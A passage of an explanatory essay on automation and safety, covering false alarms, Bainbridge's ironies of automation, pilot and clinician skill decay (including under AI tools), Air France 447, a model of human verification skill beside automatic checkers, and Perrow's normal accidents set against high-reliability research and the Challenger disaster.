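- There are 99,900 checks without one, and 1 percent of these produce 999 false alarms.

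**share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%**

The operator has to investigate about eleven alarms to find one fault. Catching every fault would hardly change this, because almost all the alarms come from the much larger number of checks where nothing is wrong. Reducing the rate of false alarms helps far more:

| Detector | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
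|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every fault | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Needs stronger evidence before it sounds | 94 | 100 | About half |
| Sounds only if two independent sensors agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The third detector is the original with a higher criterion, in the sense used for Mackworth's watchers, so it gives fewer false alarms but misses five more faults. The fourth looks much better, but only if its sensors fail independently. Two sensors that share a power supply or sit in the same leaking steam may be wrong at the same time.

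Operators learn how often an alarm is real. In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most people responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were real. An operator who did this with the original detector, choosing at random which alarms to answer, would respond to only about 9 of the 100 faults, even though the detector would still catch 99.

Something similar happened with the drain pipe below the relief valve at Three Mile Island. A hot pipe should have alerted operators that the valve was open, and one procedure required them to close the backup valve if the pipe went above 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks, so high readings had come to look normal. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered the reading as about 230°F and attributed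 it to heat left over from when the valve had first opened.

People may also turn off a troublesome alarm. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

### Whether redesign helps

Alarm overload can be severe in hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alerts for 461 patients, about 380,000 of them audible. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

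Unnecessary alarms seem to slow nurses down. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and reported in 2015 that the nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if they had recently heard many that needed no action. The researchers observed ordinary shifts, so a busy ward could partly explain both the alarms and the delays. Still, the result is what one would expect if people learn from false alarms.

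Hospitals have had considerable success in reducing the noise. On a heart unit at Boston Medical Center, staff turned off the sound for minor warnings on the monitors and reclassified the important ones as crises that a nurse had to attend to. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and that they knew of no patients harmed by the change.

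This is good evidence that most of the noise was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that patients were safer, because the study compared one unit before and after the change, and serious missed alarms are rare. If a hospital treats 300 patients without a harmful miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To detect a small change in harm, researchers need many more patients and similar wards that keep the old alarms for comparison.

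In a refinery, a redesign that reduces alarms on ordinary days may not prevent a flood of alarms during a major upset. Hundreds of alarms can depend on the same pump or power supply and stay silent until it fails, whereas hospital alarms mostly come from patients whose conditions are unrelated, so removing a false alarm at one bed makes the ward that much quieter. The company can test the redesign by replaying a major upset in a simulator, giving some crews the old alarms and others the new ones, and measuring how long each crew takes to find the fault.

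## Why automation weakens skills it still depends on, 1983 onward

The accident investigator Barry Strauch (2017) recalls that after Three Mile Island, some managers, designers and regulators wanted to prevent operator errors by removing the operators. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that people would still have to step in when the automatic equipment failed, but that automation would take away the practice they needed to do it well.

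### Early signs in the cockpit

Three years earlier, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami (not the Wiener who founded cybernetics) and Renwick Curry of NASA had raised a similar worry about airliners in *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980). They did not oppose automation. Since 1974, a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground had sharply reduced crashes into terrain. Automation also saved fuel, and an analysis of one large airline had found that using 3 percent less fuel could raise its profits by 23 percent.

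But they doubted that automation could eliminate human error. They described a twin-engine aircraft with a device that responded to an engine failure on take-off by turning the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On one flight, a broken hose triggered it while both engines were working. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people.

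Instructors had noticed a loss of flying skill in copilots who left highly automated wide-body jets to become captains of simpler aircraft, although no accident report had yet blamed automation for such a loss. One training manager had doubled the en-route training for copilots who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the automated L-1011. Many pilots seemed to have discovered the problem themselves and regularly switched off the autopilot to practise. Wiener and Curry asked how quickly skills fade, how much practice would prevent it, and whether a simulator would be enough, questions that researchers took decades to answer even in part.

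### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. She argued that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever is too difficult to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will manage them.

Operators of automated equipment have to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, and the process swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may therefore control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings.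 Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

The operator also has to work out what is wrong. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without this experience would mean little to trainees, who would soon forget it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

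Even an expert needs time to catch up. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they not only knew the current readings but had also worked out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has had no chance to do this, as Fitts and colleagues had pointed out in 1951.

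Finally, citing Mackworth's clock test, she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but then somebody must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators also had to judge the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only ask whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task," asking how the operator would know which decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

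She overstated these last two points. Checking a decision can be much easier than making it. A pilot who cannot calculate the most economical descent can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain. The half-hour limit is also too strict for many real displays, since the students at the mock air traffic console missed almost nothing in two hours. Her argument about skill and knowledge does not depend on either point.

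### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's advice depended on how much time a failure leaves:

| Situation | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | An aircraft cannot stop in the air |
| The failure takes seconds | Build a reliable automatic response | If nobody can build one and the harm would be unacceptable, the plant should not exist |
| There is a little more time | Drill the response on a realistic simulator until it is automatic | Somebody has to foresee every type of failure |
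| There are several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and act | The operator still needs the skill and knowledge |

To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew that some managers would laugh at this, and recommended that their operators practice on simulators instead. At one automated plant, operators already switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

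Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover these faults either. Companies expect operators to work out what to do themselves, even though they trained them to follow instructions.

Designers could also make failures easier to notice. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep a leaking tank at the right level by opening the inlet wider and wider, so the operator would see nothing unusual in the level until the inlet could open no further. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to report unusual movements like this and to fail obviously. If operators had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should decide by a method and at a speed they could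 follow, even if another method was more efficient.

All of this costs money, and the spending is hardest to justify where it is most needed. A plant that almost never breaks down may need the largest training budget, because its operators get so little practice at handling breakdowns.

### How the argument has aged

Strauch thought that Bainbridge had anticipated accidents that happened decades later. He had helped investigate one, on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* in 2006. The captain and another senior officer had given the automatic steering a setting unsuited to the sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. They let the ship turn more sharply, which silenced the alarms, and then left the second mate in charge. He took the wheel, as operators are taught to do when automation behaves strangely. As Bainbridge had predicted, he could not tell the fault from the effects of his own steering,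 and each correction made the ship swing further. It heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

She had also warned that a supervisor who is out of practice will be no better than the operator at taking over. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, its operators in Canada misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They asked their supervisors for help, and the supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped.

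Automation can also hide poor skills that it did not cause, as it did before a 1994 crash in Columbus, Ohio. The captain had twice failed flight examinations before passing them, once partly because of trouble with instrument approaches. He then usually let the autopilot fly such approaches, so nobody saw how weak he was. On the accident flight, in cloud and snow, he concentrated on the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Because of cases like this, researchers cannot assume that a weak pilot in an automated cockpit used to be better.

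Designers often assume that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identified this assumption, which Bainbridge had not discussed explicitly, and called it the substitution principle. It fails whenever the tasks affect one another.

They also applied her idea of an irony to training, procedures and design. All three try to make people more predictable, but organisations depend on people to adapt when the plan does not fit. In one hospital study they cite, anaesthetists had to rearrange a new monitor's display before every heart operation to make it usable, and came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker are right that most systems need this kind of adjustment. But the second mate's steering was also an adaptation, and whether an adaptation helps or harms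 depends largely on the person's skill.

### Testing pilots in simulators

An early study suggested that skills fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where they were and recognising abnormal situations.

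Airline pilots fly constantly, but a computer does much of the work. To see how this affects their manual flying skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience. All had learned to fly by hand from basic instruments, but only two ever practised with the autopilot and all other aids turned off.

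As they flew, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The first three rows below come from the arrival phase:

| | Autopilot on | By hand, with computed steering guidance | By hand, from basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course assignments missed | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed assignments missed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude assignments missed | 2% | 10% | 10% |
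| Thoughts unrelated to the flight | 20% | 12% | 7% |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, and Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact.

Their thinking skills had held up less well. When the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them ever practised, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet. An error that large suggests a pilot has lost track of the next step, since clumsy handling usually causes smaller errors. The pilots also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on these tasks.

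This fits the 1971 result, but the experiment included only 16 pilots, and nobody had tested them before they spent years in automated cockpits. They had all learned the old methods thoroughly, so the experiment also provides little evidence about pilots who hadn't.

Other researchers found more trouble with hand-flying itself. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots a harder task than Casner's. They hand-flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine dead, then had to abandon the landing because they could not see the runway. An examiner rated 78 percent of them good and 22 percent tolerable but weak. Seventy-seven percent of the pilots told Ebbatson they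 thought automation had made their skills worse.

The number of approaches the pilots had recently flown by hand predicted, to some extent, how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots had flown between 0 and 10 approaches by hand in the previous month, and those who had flown more kept their speed steadier (a correlation of −0.44 with the variation in speed). Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. Ebbatson and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2010.

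Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of flying, so chance alone would produce about four significant results at the usual 5 percent level. He found 12, and in every one, pilots with more practice made smaller errors or used the controls more gently. A real relationship is therefore likely, but practice may not be the cause, since pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. The pilots had also just passed their annual check in the same simulator, so the study probably underestimated how much pilots differ on an ordinary day.

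*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared short-haul pilots, who make 16 or 17 landings a month, with long-haul pilots, who make only two or three. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, the long-haul crews flew a manual approach less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Comparing fleets reduces the problem of self-selection, because a liking for hand-flying affects which fleet a pilot flies in less than it affects the decision to switch off an autopilot. The fleets may still differ in other ways, such as age and fatigue. Long-haul pilots also get less practice mainly because they land less often, which would be true even if their aircraft had no autopilot.

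Together, these studies make it likely that pilots' hand-flying gets worse without recent practice, and that their knowledge of what to do next fades sooner than their skill at handling the controls. A stronger test would randomly assign some pilots to extra practice and follow both groups for years.

### Doctors and programmers who use AI

In medicine, researchers have measured the same people's work before and after automation was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. If the two groups of patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would previously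 have found.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider this the closest evidence they have on how well people check without a machine after getting used to one. But the study did not assign patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have put less effort into procedures without the AI. In the second case, their skill might return as soon as they paid attention.

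Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment, but it tested learning rather than forgetting. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Among programmers with the assistant, those who asked it to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

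One session cannot show whether the gap would last or whether experienced programmers lose what they already know. The result is relevant to Bainbridge's worry that the next generation may reach senior jobs without the knowledge their predecessors gained by doing the work.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

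The aircraft was flying normally, and the copilots needed only to keep its nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up. He also overcorrected as the aircraft rolled from side to side, because controls need a gentler touch in thin air. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

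The tubes cleared in less than a minute, but by then the crew no longer understood what was happening. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computer rejected it as invalid and the warning stopped. Later, when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action appeared to trigger the warning. The captain returned but could not work out the situation in time. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

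Most of Bainbridge's argument applies here. The copilots had to take over suddenly, when the instruments were already wrong, in a type of flying they almost never did by hand. They overcorrected, as she expected someone out of practice to do. Strauch adds that several speed and stall alarms sounded together, which made it harder to find the cause.

But this is weaker evidence of skill decay than it appears. French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, so they could not have lost those skills. Knowing the aircraft's state mattered at least as much as skill. If somebody had told them in the first few seconds that the speed readings were false and the aircraft was fine, they would probably have had to do very little. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and landed safely,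 so the task was possible.

### Rules that require practice

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. Neither required a specific amount of manual flying.

Airlines disagreed about how much manual flying to allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that some European operators told pilots to use full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged them to disconnect it whenever they could below a certain altitude. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 discouraged even occasional manual flying, according to Strauch.

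In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General checked what the FAA's encouragement had achieved. Gan and Gan report that the auditor found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying and was poorly equipped to determine how often they flew manually. So nobody could say whether the guidance had worked. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the UN's aviation agency also concluded that many pilots depend too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

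Regulations do require some kinds of practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement with a few minutes of hand-flying, so it does little to maintain the skills that the copilots of Air France 447 needed.

Reactor operators face stricter rules. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Ordinary shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little experience of emergencies. They therefore also practise certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and pass an annual operating test. This combination addresses more of Bainbridge's concerns than a minimum number of landings does. It is unclear whether 56 hours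 a quarter is the right amount, because the shift rule sets how much operators must practise but not how well they must perform afterwards.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Even organisations that take safety seriously have a reason to let practice decline. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, describe it with a mathematical model in which an organisation uses people and an automatic checker to look for errors, for example in software changes. The checker sometimes stops working, and the organisation chooses how much practice to pay for.

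The model measures detection with d′, the sensitivity measure used to study radar watchers. If the people and the checker provide independent evidence, the squares add up:

**d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution**

The 0.25 is what people can manage without special training. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of good work, so it detects a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors. Putting some numbers into these formulas shows what happens when human skill rises from 2 to 3:

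| Checker's contribution | Errors detected with skill 2 | Errors detected with skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (checker not working) | 44% | 56% |
| 2.25 (weak checker) | 68% | 76% |
| 16 (strong checker) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The extra skill makes a difference of 12 percentage points when the checker is down, but only about a tenth of a point when a strong checker is working. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore pay for less practice as the checker improves.

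Gan and Gan calculated how far this would go after the checker had worked for a long time without interruption. Their figures are an illustration, based on costs and rates of forgetting that they chose, and do not describe any real organisation:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
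| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example is not careless, because it bears the full consequences of every error. The strong checker also works better on average. Over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 percent with the weak one. During interruptions alone, however, it misses 41.3 percent with the strong checker and 23.0 percent with the weak one.

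If errors during an interruption could be catastrophic, the organisation may want a minimum standard as well as a good average. Requiring people to be able to catch at least half of the errors without the strong checker would add about 15 percent to the organisation's costs. A cheaper option is for staff to flag work more readily during an interruption. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent, its unpractised staff detect 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5 percent.

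Retraining people after a failure is not enough, because training takes time. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training starts to help after four periods. Staff who begin at 1 will have fallen to about 0.73 by the fourth period. To never fall below 1, they have to begin at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37.

The central result assumes that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, for instance by producing results that only an expert can interpret. The model also assumes that everybody knows when the checker has failed. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that people have otherwise verified and testing staff with and without the checker. Repeating the test over time would show whether skill is fading, and testing the checker alone on new cases would show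 whether it had become worse unnoticed.

### The safety record

The main objection to this argument is that flying became much safer as automation spread. When Bainbridge's paper appeared, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. In 2017, Strauch found only two fatal commercial accidents there since the start of 2009, and accidents had also become less frequent at refineries and nuclear plants. Fatal airline accidents still happen, such as the January 2025 collision near Washington between a regional jet and an army helicopter, which killed 67 people, but they are far rarer than in 1983.

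The low number of crashes is strong evidence that automation has not made flying more dangerous overall. Bainbridge did not claim that it had, and accidents can become rarer even as pilots become less likely to recover the aircraft when automation fails. Still, the record limits how far her argument can be taken, because lost skill is unlikely to be causing a great many crashes when so few occur.

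Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training as well as automation. Several of the devices he praises warn pilots about mountains, storms and other aircraft rather than flying the plane. This is close to what Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951, when they proposed that machines monitor people. The warnings don't take away pilots' practice, so an airline could keep them and still ask its pilots to fly by hand more often.

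Practising manual flying on real flights has its own risks, however. Ebbatson describes the crew of an Airbus A321 who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was good. They failed to select the correct mode, ended up too high, and then let the speed drop too far. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. The investigators blamed inadequate manual flying skill. Practising in a simulator avoids this danger, but the airline has to pay for it and do without the pilots while they train.

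## The dispute over whether some accidents are unavoidable, 1984 onward

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had advised the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone involved does the job properly. This matters because better displays and more practice are worth paying for only if a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents.

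Perrow starts from the fact that nothing is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes, so designers add safeguards. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and get past the safeguards. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and he thought the crew could easily have handled any of the four alone. He called such an accident "normal" because the possibility comes with the design, not because it happens often.

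### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is **interactive complexity**, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that saves fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, because a fault in the first stage can show up as a strange temperature in the second. An assembly line lacks it, because when a machine in the middle stops, everyone can see why the machines after it are idle. Perrow called such systems linear.

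The second property is **tight coupling**, which means that a system has little slack. Its steps have to follow a fixed order without delay, and it has few substitutes for a missing part or person. A university is loosely coupled, since somebody else can teach an absent lecturer's class. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can hold the water back once the wall gives way, but it is also linear, because the source of the flood is obvious.

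Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes, and drew conclusions about who should be in charge:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, railways, power grids: central command | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: both, which conflict |
| **Loosely coupled** | Most factories, post offices: either will do | Universities, research firms: local discretion |

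Suppose a gauge shows pressure rising in one vessel of a chemical plant. The operator beside the vessel suspects the gauge is faulty and wants ten minutes to check. Staff in the control centre can see that other vessels depend on this one, and they want everyone to begin the shutdown immediately. The shutdown may cause new trouble for no reason if the gauge is wrong, but ten minutes is too long to wait if it is right.

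Complex systems need local discretion because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Central managers, like Ashby's general with his ten signallers, cannot take in enough detail. Tightly coupled systems need central command because there is no time to confer and only central managers can see the whole system. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both at once. Most of the risky systems he studied favoured central control.

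### How a safety device can cause an accident

In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was also a recent improvement.

Adding protection can backfire, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a plant needs its emergency pumps a million times. Each pump fails independently in 1 case in 100, and a basement flood disables all of them in 1 case in 1,000.

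| Arrangement | Times no pump works, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Two pumps | About 1,100 |
| Three pumps | About 1,001 |
| Three pumps, with shared wiring that disables all of them 200 times | About 1,201 |

The third pump prevents only about 99 failures, because it sits in the same basement as the others. If connecting it creates a new shared fault, the plant can end up less safe than it was with two pumps. But the third pump would still have been worth having if the wiring had failed only 20 times.

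Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also simplify a design or remove the hazard. They add that engineers can protect people without predicting every cause of an accident, as they do when they put lifeboats on ships. The criticism is only partly fair. Perrow did recommend loosening and simplifying dangerous systems, and he objected, for example, to storing spent fuel on top of nuclear plants when there was no engineering reason to do so. He wanted society to abandon a system only if its potential for catastrophe was extreme and nobody could redesign it or scale it back enough.

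### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that should fail by this reasoning but apparently did not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described US aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. The crew was young and largely inexperienced, and was almost entirely replaced about every forty months.

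The researchers found that flight operations on a carrier departed from the ship's steep formal hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on the deck could stop all flying without asking anyone, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and seldom needed a direct order to reach a decision.

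La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, described organisations like this as switching between patterns of authority. In quiet periods, senior staff make the decisions. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank, and for certain emergencies a rehearsed plan assigns the roles. If this works, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought, because an organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next. The psychologist Karl Weick had suggested another solution to the dilemma in 1987. In his view, people who have absorbed the same values and assumptions through long training can decide on the spot and still act much as the centre would have wanted.

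The carriers also relied on people checking one another. Before each landing, crews adjusted the four engines controlling the cables that catch the aircraft to suit its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people listened in while others repeated the settings aloud. Aircraft had landed this way on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error. Experienced crew thought six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years.

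Carrier crews trained constantly, and most people on board were teaching one job while learning another. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise. So even researchers who admired this reliability thought it was expensive and easy to lose.

Air traffic control had a similarly strong safety record. La Porte (1988), in *The United States Air Traffic System*, reported that controllers handled aircraft 73 million times in 1980 without a mid-air collision. They had to keep high-flying aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a controller who broke this rule three times in a career lost the job.

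### Whether these were the right organisations to study

The five-mile rule is also the best argument against using air traffic control to refute Perrow, because the space between aircraft gives a controller time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened its coupling, and that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte himself considered air traffic control less tightly coupled than railways or power networks. The safe organisations that the Berkeley group found may therefore not have been the complex, tightly coupled kind in which Perrow expected accidents.

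The group also studied Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, which has much less slack. Critics can also apply this objection too freely. If they treat a good safety record as proof that a system was loosely coupled, no safe organisation could count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

Dulac and colleagues have a better point about goals. A carrier on exercise can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm, whereas a refinery that stops production loses money and a warship in combat may lose the battle. But their evidence from combat is weak. They cite the grounding of the *Enterprise*, which happened during an exercise off San Diego, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the *Vincennes*, which was a cruiser. They also note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. The million correct cable settings show that one dangerous task went very well, but not that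 the ship as a whole was safe.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. The case should have favoured the Berkeley group's high reliability theory, because the military had ample money and strict discipline, everybody understood the stakes, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. Sagan checked whether the archives showed what the theory predicts, such as redundancy that worked and honest learning from mistakes.

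He found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba for extra warning. On 28 October 1962, its operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

In another case, the Air Force added a second backup by keeping a bomber with nuclear weapons flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If contact with the radar was suddenly lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, as commanders would have expected in a Soviet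 attack.

A near miss is ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. Sagan's findings about learning are harder to reconcile with high reliability theory, which depends on organisations studying their mistakes. The organisation he examined was disciplined and well funded, but it often hid its mistakes. Units covered up incidents to protect themselves, and some accidents disappeared from the official histories. Perrow accepted Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory, since it added group interests and limited understanding to the reasons for failure.

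### How warnings became acceptable at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past them. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981.

After years of studying records and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers tested how much damage the seal could withstand, found that the O-rings were well within that limit, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights then counted as expected, and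 worse damage only had to be explained in the same way. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Financial pressure made it harder for NASA to delay shuttle launches. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, traces this pressure to a bargain in which NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself. The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never reached, so engineers could get a delay only if their data clearly showed a serious threat.

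The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold but could not prove their case. The discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

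The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without disaster were also less reassuring than they seemed. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen 38 percent of the time (0.96²⁴).

*Challenger* fits neither theory neatly. Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes about a part they knew was damaged. But NASA also had several safeguards the Berkeley group recommended, including repeated reviews and a second O-ring in each joint. The second O-ring gave engineers a reason to tolerate damage to the first.

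Vaughan later compared NASA with air traffic control, which was also short of money but stayed safe. One difference in technology was that controllers handled standard aircraft in familiar ways, whereas the shuttle was experimental and engineers learned about its faults by flying it. Procedures that work well for a familiar machine may make people overconfident about a new one.

### Measuring complexity and counting accidents

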